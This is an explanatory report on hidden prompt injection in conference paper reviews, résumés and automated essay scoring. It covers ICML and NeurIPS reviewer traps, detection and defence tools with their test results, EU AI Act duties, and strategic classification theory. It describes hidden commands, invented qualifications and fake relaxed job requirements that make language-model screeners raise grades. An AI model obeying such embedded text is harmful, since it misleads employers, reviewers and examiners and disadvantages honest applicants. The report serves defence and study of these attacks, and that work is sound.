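Shah shared the method with the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, who also hid instructions in submitted papers. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook bans reviewers from using language models except on papers where NeurIPS specifically allows them, and then only the model it provides. The handbook also forbids authors to hide prompts, so reviewers who found one had good reason to suspect the authors.

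Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the hidden text because he sometimes converts papers into Word documents to review them. He told The Transmitter that he initially rejected the first of the eight papers he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He withdrew the accusation after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading about others on Reddit. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. NeurIPS said it was telling reviewers who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't reach reviewers who give a low score without mentioning the prompt.

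Auer also objected to the trap in principle. "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects," he wrote on LinkedIn. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. She called it a "poor mechanism" that wouldn't solve the larger problems of peer review, and said reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

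Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for them at ICML. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated text without making any effort. Shah helped invent the method and ran it, so people who disliked it may have been less likely to tell him. But the praise in the anonymous survey suggests that the support was real.

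The complaint about trust seems weak in ICML's case. The reviewers under the ban had agreed to it, and some authors had submitted their papers on the understanding that no reviewer would give them to a chatbot. Those authors need to trust the process too, and they have little reason to if nobody enforces the ban. The trap poses little risk to reviewers who follow the rules, because the chance of even one false match across the conference is 1 in 10,000.

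Atito's point about blame is stronger. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often told Kim and colleagues that they had too many papers to review or weren't sure what the rules allowed. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, from 6,538 to 24,661, and catching a few hundred reviewers doesn't reduce that workload. In the short term it adds to the work, because somebody has to replace the deleted reviews.

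It is also unclear how much the ban improves decisions. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors allowed limited AI use and randomly moved a tenth of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. But the experiment compared two policies that many reviewers broke, and some papers left under the permissive policy also had reviewers who were under the ban. It doesn't show that a review pasted from a chatbot is as good as one written by a person. ICML defended the penalties on the grounds that reviewers had broken their agreement, and said it was not judging the quality of their reviews.

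The mistaken accusations at NeurIPS are the most serious objection, because they could hurt authors who had done nothing wrong. The organisers could prevent most of them by announcing that every paper contains a hidden mark. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective. That is a reason to keep the phrases secret, but ICML's experience suggests that hundreds of reviewers will still be caught even if they know in general that the trap exists.

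Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how reliable the NeurIPS trap is. The Transmitter reports that one of the planted phrases is "The claims of the paper", which a reviewer could easily write without AI. If NeurIPS drew its phrases at random from a very long list, as ICML did, an occasional ordinary phrase would do little harm. If it used the same few phrases in every paper, ICML's error rate would not apply, and a match would be much weaker evidence that a reviewer had used AI.

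## Detecting hidden text and limiting what it can do

The traps at ICML and NeurIPS worked because chatbots followed text that their users couldn't see. Employers, exam boards and conferences that use a model for their own assessments want it to ignore such text. They can search each file for hidden text before the model reads it, or arrange the model's input so that hidden text has less effect.

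### Comparing the page with the extracted text

The most direct check for hidden text is to compare the page a person sees with the text that software extracts. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, calls this the OCR consistency test. OCR (optical character recognition) software reads letters from a picture. For each block of text it checks, Murray's program, also called PhantomLint, does the following:

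1. It finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies.
2. It makes a picture of that area and reads the picture with OCR.
3. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result.

If the list is empty, the block passes. Any words left over may be hidden text.

The test doesn't require knowing how the author hid the text, because white letters, microscopic letters and letters underneath an image are all missing from the picture. Murray made 26 files using a range of hiding methods, and PhantomLint found the hidden text in all of them. Researchers used the same idea before chatbots, comparing what a web crawler collects with what a visitor sees to catch sites that hide search terms.

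OCR can read off-white letters on a white page that nobody would notice, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first. OCR also misreads some text that people can read. Murray ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025 that were still available, and it raised three false alarms (0.092%). Two came from non-English letters and one from a passage that the authors had deliberately set in very small type.

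PhantomLint found no real hidden prompts in those papers, although ICML had reported a handful among its accepted papers. The authors may have removed them from the final versions, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

It could have missed some because it applies the OCR test only to passages that resemble one of ten stock phrases, such as a request for a positive review. This saves time and avoids false alarms, but a hidden list of accounting skills resembles none of the ten and would probably go undetected. Most hidden text in real résumés is of this kind, and hireEZ's detectors catch it by looking for hidden text before checking its content.

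PhantomLint also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, 65 of them CVs. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because Murray found most of them by searching the web for phrases much like the ten on the program's list.

PhantomLint needs only modest computing time. It took 68 seconds per ICML paper on a laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. At that speed, scanning ICML's 24,661 submissions for 2026 would take about 19 days on one laptop, or about one day on 20 laptops.

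An employer could run the OCR test on every block of a résumé to catch hidden keywords too, but then every OCR mistake would count as a difference between page and text. Harmless differences are also common. A template may contain leftover placeholder text, and converting a file between formats can leave fragments behind or scramble unusual characters. A searchable scan has an invisible layer of text on purpose. It should pass the OCR test because the layer matches the picture, but a cruder rule against all invisible text would flag it.

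People sometimes hide real instructions for reasons other than gaining an advantage. One preprint that Murray found contained an instruction for AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered" so that the authors could detect them, a tactic that ICML's 2025 rules allowed. One CV contained an instruction for the model to write a story about Shrek.

### Giving the model only what a person can see

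An employer can also use the rendered page to remove hidden text without accusing anyone. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) advises software developers to extract only the text that appears on the page. Hidden keywords then don't help the applicant, and nobody has to decide whether the applicant or a template put them there.

Using software to read the text from pictures of the pages seems the best first step, because it works as well on a hidden skills list as on a hidden command. However, the software will sometimes misread an honest applicant's name or qualifications. Mu and colleagues recommend keeping the original file as well as the cleaned text, so that someone can later check what the software removed.

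### Warning the model or training it

Cleaning can miss some hidden text, so how the model treats the text that remains also matters. Mu and colleagues tested two ways of making a résumé screener more resistant to it. One was to add a single sentence to the employer's instructions, telling the model to class anyone who tries to cheat as "not a match".

The other was extra training. The researchers took 10,000 general examples, each with a task and an accompanying text, and inserted an unrelated instruction into each text. They then trained the model to point out the inserted instruction instead of following it. In one example, they put a request to list smartphone features into a text about aircraft parts. None of the training examples were résumés. Because the inserted instructions were harmless, the model had to learn to recognise instructions that were out of place rather than ones that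 looked malicious.

The table shows how often each attack raised a candidate's grade. The last row shows the share of candidates the model accepted when nobody was cheating. The averages cover the four rows above them.

| | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Hidden invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
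| Hidden keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Hidden changes to the job requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| **Average attack success** | **42.2%** | **32.1%** | **26.8%** | **16.0%** |
| **Honest candidates accepted** | **46.2%** | **33.7%** | **35.9%** | **26.8%** |

The most successful attack was hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the requirements, for example by making the job entry-level. The warning had almost no effect on this attack, perhaps because the model treated the text as an update from the employer rather than as an attempt to cheat. Training helped most against this attack and least against hidden keywords, which contain no instruction for the model to detect.

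Mu and colleagues summarise the warning as a 10.1% cut in attacks for a 12.5% rise in false rejections. Both figures are percentage points, which makes the harm to honest candidates look smaller than it was. In relative terms, acceptances of honest candidates fell by more than a quarter, from 46.2% to 33.7%, and attack success fell by slightly less than a quarter. Some of the fall in attack success may have come from the model rejecting more candidates of every kind. Training gave a better trade-off, cutting attack success by 36% and honest acceptances by 22%. The two defences together cut attack success by 62% and honest acceptances by 42%, which few employers would tolerate.

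These results appear to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B, whose acceptance rate elsewhere in the paper is also 46.2%. The warning protected some other models much more. On GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, it cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 92.3% to 22.5%, and on GPT-4o Mini it cut the success rate of altered requirements from 97.5% to 44.2%. The paper doesn't separately report how many honest candidates those models rejected, so the warning may have harmed honest candidates less there or just as much.

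The wording of the warning may be part of the problem. It tells the model to reject suspected cheats, so the model also rejects honest people it wrongly flags. An instruction to ignore anything that looks like a command and grade the rest might do less damage, though Mu and colleagues didn't test one.

### Keeping the document apart from the instructions

Many employers rent a model over the internet and can't retrain it, but they can control how their software combines the résumé with their instructions. The crudest software pastes the résumé straight after the instructions, with nothing to separate the two. Barach's ResumeShield places the résumé between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as material to assess, never as instructions to follow. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't close the section early and write outside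 it.

ResumeShield also has three filters, which remove text that wouldn't appear on the page, restore disguised characters and delete phrases that look like commands. Barach tested its parts separately on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an attack. Half the attacks used well-known phrases, and half were reworded to get past the phrase filter.

All 72 attacks worked on the unprotected system. Twelve (16.7%) still worked when the system used all three filters without separation, and none worked when it used separation alone.

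That zero follows from the test's design. Barach's screener was a simple program rather than a language model, and it was written to obey commands outside the markers and ignore commands inside them, so separation could not fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects some attacks to succeed on a real model, but maintains that the test establishes the order of the two defences, with separation ahead of filtering.

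Even the ranking of the two defenses depends on the assumption. If a real model obeyed commands inside the markers 20% of the time, separation alone would let through 20% of the attacks, slightly more than the filters did. Using both would let through about 3%, if the attacks that beat the filters were no more likely than the others to beat the markers. The safer conclusion is that an employer should use both.

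Tests on real models by Akdemir and Levy and by Roy and colleagues suggest that separation helps a great deal, but much less on some models than on others.

ResumeShield has other limits. One person wrote both the attacks and the defence, and its first version can't read PDF or Word files, the formats most applicants use. Its main advantage is speed. It adds less than half a millisecond per document, although the test documents averaged only 462 characters, far shorter than a normal résumé.

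Barach's detector, which runs separately from the filters, caught 68 of the 72 attacks. The four it missed were reworded commands in plain view. Barach calls this a dilemma for the attacker, because software can detect a hidden command and anyone who reads the page can notice a visible one. The argument is sound for commands if someone does read the page, but it is much weaker for a list of skills, which looks normal in plain view.

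### How many honest people a detector flags

A detector that is rarely wrong about honest documents can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because honest documents are so much more common. Suppose that 1 document in 100 contains a deliberate attempt to game the assessor, about the rate that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés. Among 10,000 documents, that makes 100 cheats and 9,900 honest people. If the detector catches 90 of the cheats, then

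share of flagged people who are honest = honest people flagged / (honest people flagged + 90)

| False-alarm rate | Honest people flagged | Cheats flagged | Share of flagged people who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.092% | 9 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 85% |
| 9% | 891 | 90 | 91% |

The first is PhantomLint's rate on ICML papers. The last is an approximate upper limit for ResumeShield's detector, which flagged none of the 32 clean documents. With so few documents, the true rate could still be about 9%.

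PhantomLint's false-positive rate would probably be higher on résumés, because applicants use hundreds of designs, whereas most machine-learning papers follow the same conference template. When fewer than 1 in 100 people cheat, even a low false-positive rate can mean that many of those flagged are innocent. PhantomLint flagged three ICML papers, and none of their authors had cheated.

The errors won't fall evenly either. A program that mishandles non-English letters will flag applicants of some nationalities more often than others. Barach expects unfair flags to depend on the tools and templates that applicants can get. If a template causes a false flag, an applicant who sends the same résumé to 20 employers with the same detector will probably be flagged 20 times, and each employer will see it as an isolated case.

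By the same calculation, about 1,240 of the 9,900 honest candidates would lose their place if the screener used the warning that Mu and colleagues tested. The warning produces no flag, so none of them would know there was anything to appeal.

An appeal should start by showing the accused person the exact words the software found, where they were in the file, and a picture of the page beside the extracted text. This would resolve many false alarms, because a watermark or a misread letter is obvious once someone looks. It should happen before the decision is final, since a vacancy may be filled or a conference over by the time a later appeal succeeds.

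Someone who did submit hidden text should still have a chance to explain it, by naming the template or co-author it came from. The comparison proves that the text is there, but not who put it there or why. If the hidden text is a list of skills, the fairest remedy is usually to delete it and assess the rest. A command to award top marks is harder to explain innocently, though a co-author may have added it without the others knowing. Whoever hears the appeal should be able to overturn the result, and should judge the document without seeing the software's score.

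### What gets through in plain sight

None of these defences deals with gaming that a person can see. The OCR test passes a padded essay because every word of it is on the page. Separation doesn't help either, since the essay contains no instruction. Scorers need other checks for padding, and those can be narrow too. For example, the e-rater advisory flags BABEL's essays but probably not a student's long-winded ones.

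Visible flattery is harder to handle because it falls between information and instruction. A line of praise like the one Baxi and colleagues tested could go in a résumé's opening summary, where many honest applicants write something similar. The model is supposed to read the summary, so the employer can't tell it to ignore everything there. The employer can ask it to grade each requirement separately and quote the evidence for each grade. General praise should then have less influence, but this won't help if the evidence is made up.

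None of these methods works against false claims. Barach treats an invented qualification in visible text as a verification problem, since the model is assessing the text as intended. Cleaning the file may even make lying relatively more attractive, since nothing suggests that invented experience has to be hidden to work. An employer has to check such claims or ask the candidate to demonstrate the skill.

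### Human review, supervised tests and penalties

A person who reads the original document will notice some of what the software misses, but organisations automated the work because reading everything takes so much time. At three minutes each, 10,000 documents take 500 hours. Checking only the 189 flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate takes under ten hours, and checking a random sample of another 200 for new tricks would take ten more.

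Human review is an imperfect check on automated screening. Mu and colleagues asked three people with experience of hiring in software or machine learning to grade 61 job-candidate pairs on the models' three-level scale. All three agreed on only 20, so a reviewer who overrules the machine on a borderline case may just have different taste. Human review is more useful on clear cases. All three reviewers rejected 19 of the candidates, and the models rejected the same candidates 94.7% of the time when there was no attack. With an attack, the models raised 42.2% of their grades for these candidates. A reviewer who opened those résumés would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

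That depends on the reviewer forming an independent opinion. People tend to trust a computer's output too readily, a habit known as automation bias. A recruiter who sees "strong match, 96%" before opening the résumé may look for reasons to agree. Reviewers would do better to read at least some documents before seeing the score, and to read the documents themselves rather than the model's summaries, which may repeat the manipulated claims.

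Supervised tests reduce the incentive to manipulate a document, because less depends on it. An employer could use résumés only for a rough first selection and then give candidates a short practical task. An examiner can have students type into a plain text box on a locked-down computer, which removes hidden white text and prevents students from consulting a chatbot. But supervision doesn't stop people from memorising text to type, such as the templates used in the Pearson Test of English. Practical tasks also take time, and applicants with jobs or children have less of it. Peer review has no real equivalent, though reviewers can ask for data and code.

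Penalties work only if people have something to lose. An applicant who expects the software to reject them anyway loses nothing if a recruiter rejects them for hidden text. A conference can do more, as ICML showed when it rejected the papers of reviewers caught by its trap, and a testing company can cancel a score. An employer could threaten to blacklist applicants, but that would severely punish an honest applicant whom a detector flagged by mistake. It seems reasonable to reserve heavy penalties for hidden commands that a person has confirmed, to announce those penalties in advance, and to simply give no credit for hidden keywords.

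### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act places special duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists recruitment and selection systems, including automated job matching and ranking tools. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, which would cover essay scoring. Reviewing scientific papers doesn't appear to be a listed use, so these duties probably don't apply to a conference that commissions AI reviews.

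Two of the Act's articles are directly relevant to gaming. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must include their accuracy levels. The fifth paragraph, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires these systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its output. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to cause model errors.

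A hidden command in a résumé seems to fit that description, because the employer has authorised the applicant to submit a résumé but not to change how the software grades it. Visible padding fits less well, because a long essay with rare words is an ordinary input that the scorer overvalues. Padding may instead fall under the general duty of accuracy.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

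Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a person to read every essay or résumé. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, and otherwise requires oversight in proportion to the risk. Karjus and colleagues read the Act as ruling out fully automated marking of important exams, which is plausible, but one could also argue that checking a sample is enough to satisfy the article. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. An employer could therefore buy software that meets the design rules and still have recruiters who approve whatever it recommends.

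None of these duties applies to hiring or exam systems yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays them until 2 December 2027. The delay came partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Providers who follow these standards can presume they comply with the matching parts of the law. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so none yet explains how well a résumé screener must resist hidden text.

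A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include those that score many state exams, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could keep using an unchanged résumé screener from 2027 indefinitely, though switching to a new language model might well count as a significant change.

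## What happens to a scoring rule when people respond to it

The defences described so far look for manipulated text or limit its effect. An assessor can also assume that some people will game the rule and design it accordingly, most simply by raising the pass mark. Computer scientists call the study of such rules strategic classification. It helps explain why a scorer that does well in trials can do badly in use, and why attempts to compensate can hurt people who don't game the rule.

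### The rule comes first and people respond

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from an example much like Perelman's wall of books. A school picks pupils by the number of books in their homes, so parents fill their attics with unread books.

They describe a game with two moves. The assessor first publishes a rule, f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to any set of features, such as an essay's length and spelling. Each person then decides whether to change their features from x to some other set y, at a cost of c(x, y). Their best response is

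the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2, the difference between +1 and −1. So a rejected person makes the cheapest change that will get them accepted, provided it costs less than 2. Everyone else leaves their features alone. The assessor sees only the changed features, but the correct decision depends on the original ones:

accuracy = share of people for whom f(changed features) matches the correct decision for their original features

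Hardt and colleagues prove that an assessor who knows the costs can learn a nearly optimal rule from a reasonable number of examples, as long as the costs have a fairly simple form, such as a fixed amount per unit to raise each feature and nothing to lower it. For costs in general, they show that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this intractability result to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

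### A worked example

Imagine that skill varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, that a job needs a skill of 0.7, and that a scorer measures skill perfectly as long as nobody games it. With a pass mark of 0.7, the right 30% of people pass. Now suppose that anyone can add up to 0.2 to their score by padding or similar tricks. (In the formula, each 0.1 would cost 1, so nobody would pay for more than 0.2.)

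Everyone with a skill of at least 0.5 can now reach the mark, so half the population passes instead of 30%. Two in five of those who pass are unqualified.

The assessor could respond by raising the mark to 0.9. Someone with a skill of 0.7 can just reach it by gaming and someone with less can't, so the right 30% can pass again. But the two-thirds of qualified people with a skill between 0.7 and 0.9 now have to game to pass, and any who refuse or don't know how will fail.

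Raising the mark from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't reduce gaming either, since a fifth of the population games under both. The people gaming are all unqualified at the lower mark and all qualified at the higher one.

The table adds the case where only half the people at each skill level can game. All percentages are shares of the whole population.

| Who can game | Pass mark | Pass | Unqualified but pass | Qualified but fail |
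|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody | 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Everyone | 0.7 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Everyone | 0.9 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Half | 0.7 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Half | 0.8 | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 0.9 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

When half of people can game the score, no pass mark gives the right result for everyone. Raising the mark from 0.7 towards 0.9 keeps out unqualified people who game, but it shuts out equally many qualified people who can't, so 10% of decisions are wrong at every mark in that range. At 0.8, the right number of people pass, but one in six of them is unqualified, and people who can game get two-thirds of the passes despite being no more skilled than the others.

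If g is the share of people who can game, then for marks between 0.7 and 0.9

share of wrong decisions = g × (0.9 − mark) + (1 − g) × (mark − 0.7)

In this example, the assessor should keep the mark at 0.7 if fewer than half of people can game the scoring rule, and raise the mark to 0.9 if more than half can.

### What a tougher rule costs qualified people

Even when everyone can game and the higher mark makes no mistakes, qualified people have to spend effort on tricks to get a result they already deserve. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden:

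social burden = average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost of being accepted

In the example, the burden on qualified people is zero at a mark of 0.7, about 0.17 at 0.8 and about 0.67 at 0.9, on the scale where acceptance is worth 2. If everyone games, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% to 100% over the same three marks. The second ten-point gain therefore adds three times as much to the burden as the first.

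Milli and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for a broad class of cost functions. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without it also imposes a higher burden. They criticise earlier work for considering only the assessor's accuracy, and recommend choosing a mark between the two extremes. That seems right for a résumé screener, because an interview can still catch an unqualified applicant who gets through, but nobody reconsiders a qualified one who was rejected.

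The burden can also differ between groups. One of their examples is grammatical errors in job applications. A native speaker's errors may be a sign of carelessness, but a careful applicant who learned English later may make them too. A scorer that can't tell these cases apart will give qualified non-native speakers lower scores, so they need to gain more points to pass whenever the employer raises the passing score.

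Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a lender who raised the threshold to guard against gaming would add more to the burden on creditworthy black borrowers than on creditworthy white ones. They assumed how hard it is to gain each extra point of credit score and didn't measure it, so their result shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

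### When gaming is cheaper for some people

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an assessor who must apply one rule to two groups, one of which can game it more easily. Each group has a cutoff that would classify its members perfectly, and the best single cutoff lies somewhere between the two. Its only errors are accepting unqualified people from the group that games more easily and rejecting qualified people from the other group. Hardt and colleagues' promise of near-perfect accuracy no longer holds, because a score of 0.8 can reflect a different level of skill in each group.

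People need time and information as well as money to game a scoring rule. The memorised passages that ETS suspected in GRE essays would have been much easier to get for candidates near a coaching school. With hidden text, the main obstacle may be a person's scruples. Pasting white keywords into a résumé takes a minute, but an applicant who considers it dishonest won't do it whatever the reward, and so belongs to the group for whom gaming is harder.

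An assessor might try to make scoring fairer by helping the disadvantaged group to game, for example with free coaching. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. In the worked example, this happens if half the people can add 0.2 to their scores by gaming, the other half can add nothing, and the pass mark is 0.7. Coaching lets the second half add up to 0.1, and the assessor raises the pass mark to 0.8 because more people can now game.

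In the coached half, the same people pass as before, but those with a skill between 0.7 and 0.8 now have to game to pass. In the other half, people with a skill between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer pass, and some of the rest have to game more. Only the assessor gains, because the share of wrong decisions falls from 10% to 5%. Subsidies don't always have this effect, but the example is a reason to be wary of treating lessons in gaming the software as a remedy for unfairness.

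### Rewarding real improvement

Coaching looks better if it also teaches people something. Hu and colleagues treat preparation for the SAT, an American university entrance test, as gaming, though they acknowledge that preparation courses cover some of the content. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that the standard theory assumes people's true quality stays the same when they change their features. If people in the worked example added 0.2 by studying, half the population would still pass at a mark of 0.7, but everyone who passed would now deserve to, so raising the mark would be a mistake.

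In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can get people to choose studying over gaming. In their main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Students can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework.

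Studying raises either mark more slowly than cheating or copying does. But if the teacher adds the two marks together, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so a student who only wants a good grade will study.

If studying added just 1 point to each piece of work, no choice of weights would have this effect. A student could replace an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the features will reward the wanted activity unless a mix of unwanted activities can match it on every feature with less effort. They also show that if no weighted sum can do it, neither can any more complicated rule that never marks people down for a higher feature value.

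This suggests that the problem with e-rater is its features rather than its use of a weighted sum. If an hour of memorising a template and long words raises every feature more than an hour of writing practice does, changing the weights won't help. ETS would need features that rise with practice but not with memorisation, such as measures of whether the essay's content makes sense.

Choosing those features requires knowing what causes what. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule brings about as

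improvement = average true quality after people respond − average true quality before

They say that a rule encourages improvement if this is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. Contributing may make people better programmers, in which case the rule encourages them to improve. Or good programmers may just tend to contribute more, in which case applicants will add contributions without getting any better. The company's past data would show the same correlation either way.

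Miller and colleagues prove that finding a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships between the features and quality. Common sense can get these relationships wrong. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality didn't raise productivity, though one might expect it to. Similarly, Page found that average word length correlates with teachers' marks, but this doesn't establish whether teaching pupils longer words would improve their writing. To find out, a researcher could teach the words to a randomly chosen group and have people mark everyone's essays.

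A scoring rule can encourage people to improve even if it uses a feature that doesn't cause quality, because improving may be the easiest way to change that feature. A high exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but studying may be the easiest way to get one if the exam is well supervised. The incentive therefore depends on how hard the feature is to change by other means, as well as on whether it causes quality.

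### Why a good trial result can mislead

An assessor usually tests a scorer on documents whose writers had no reason to game it. In the worked example, a pass mark of 0.7 would be 100% accurate in such a trial, and a pass mark of 0.9 would be 80% accurate. Once everyone games the scorer, 0.7 is 80% accurate and 0.9 is 100% accurate, so an assessor who relied on the trial would have chosen the worse rule.

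E-rater's close agreement with human markers on ordinary essays has the same limitation. Higgins and Heilman altered the answers before scoring them, which is more informative but covers only the tricks the tester thinks of.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which Hardt and colleagues state as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." The law is a useful warning, but it is too strong if taken literally. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, the grade is the student's goal but remains a good measure because studying is the best way to raise it.

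Performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a theory of what happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Strategic classification is a special case of it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app whose recommended route becomes congested because so many drivers take it, even though none of them is gaming the app. The survey also covers self-fulfilling predictions and rejects the idea that the theory is just Goodhart's law under a new name.

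D(h) usually denotes the population after an assessor starts using rule h. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) explains that this population can differ from the earlier one in almost any way, in people's true quality as well as in their features. A trial measures h on the old population, so its results may not hold for D(h), the population h will be used on.

One response is to keep retraining the scorer on recent data. If the retraining converges, it reaches what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable rule, which is the best rule for the population that its own use produces. But another rule may still perform better once people have responded to it.

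To see why, suppose that everyone in the worked example can game, and that the assessor eventually learns people's true skill. Each year it chooses the mark that would have worked best on last year's scores. At a mark of 0.7, everyone with a skill between 0.5 and 0.7 scores exactly 0.7. They are all unqualified, so the assessor raises the mark slightly, and people adjust. This continues until the mark reaches 0.8, when the people scoring exactly 0.8 have skills between 0.6 and 0.8. Half of them are qualified, so on last year's scores, raising the mark again would have rejected as many qualified people as unqualified ones. The assessor stops there with 10% of decisions wrong, though a mark of 0.9 would get every decision right.

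Pearson has repeatedly updated its template detector, which suggests that real assessors may never reach a stable rule. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should expect to keep adjusting their systems rather than aim for a final equilibrium. Pearson's experience fits this view better than it fits the neat example.

### Keeping the rule secret

Hardt and colleagues assume that the assessor publishes its rule. Many assessors would rather keep it secret, and in the worked example a mark of 0.7 would work perfectly if nobody knew how to raise their score. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but call it "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Edgenuity's pupils worked out its rule from model answers and instant marks. An employer who matches résumés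 to a job advert has already published most of the rule in the advert.

Partial secrecy can also be unfair. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that it favours insiders who know how the system works. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Authors outside those groups had the same incentive to game the recommendations but knew less about how to do it.

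Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, found that secrecy can hurt the assessor too. They define

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule − error rate when they respond to the actual rule

Suppose the assessor in the worked example expects gaming and secretly sets the mark at 0.9, but people believe it is 0.8. Those with a skill between 0.7 and 0.8 game just enough to reach 0.8, and fail. Those between 0.8 and 0.9 also fail, because they think they are safe and do nothing. The error rate is 20%, but it would have been zero if the assessor had announced the mark. The price of opacity is therefore 20 percentage points.

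Ghalme and colleagues also simulated this with 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from other people's applications and results. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw only a few examples, and still by about 4 when they saw 4,096. With few examples, about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have been approved under a public rule were turned down. One applicant would have got the loan with an unchanged application, but changed it based on a mistaken guess and was rejected. Job applicants who rewrite a good résumé because of a myth about screening software run a similar risk.

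Ghalme and colleagues compare secrecy and openness only for an assessor that has already toughened its rule in the expectation that people will game it accurately. They don't test a lenient rule that stays completely secret, and they note that people's wrong guesses can occasionally make the assessor more accurate. Their results show that it is a bad idea to toughen a rule and keep it partly secret, but not that publishing the rule is always better.

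An assessor can avoid much of the problem by publishing what it wants and keeping only its checks unpredictable. ICML did this when it published a ban on language models and used randomly chosen phrases to check for violations.

### Where the theory fits badly

In the worked example, gaming adds at most 0.2 to a score, so a mark of 0.9 still keeps out everyone with a skill below 0.7. But a hidden instruction that works can raise a score from 0.1 to the top as easily as from 0.6. If everyone can reach the top score this way and acceptance is worth the effort and risk, raising the mark achieves nothing. The assessor has to stop the instruction from working, or deter people from using it by catching and penalising those who do. Unlike a higher mark, a penalty adds no burden on honest people unless the detector flags them by mistake.

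The worked example also leaves out competition between applicants, because any number of people can pass a fixed mark. Baxi and colleagues found that the benefit of an injected sentence collapsed when most of the résumés in a pool had one.

Gaming can also be too rare to justify a tougher rule. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1% of résumés. If 1% of people in the worked example game the rule, a pass mark of 0.7 gives the wrong result for only 0.2% of the population, while a pass mark of 0.9 wrongly fails 19.8%. An employer should therefore find out how common gaming is before making its screening stricter.

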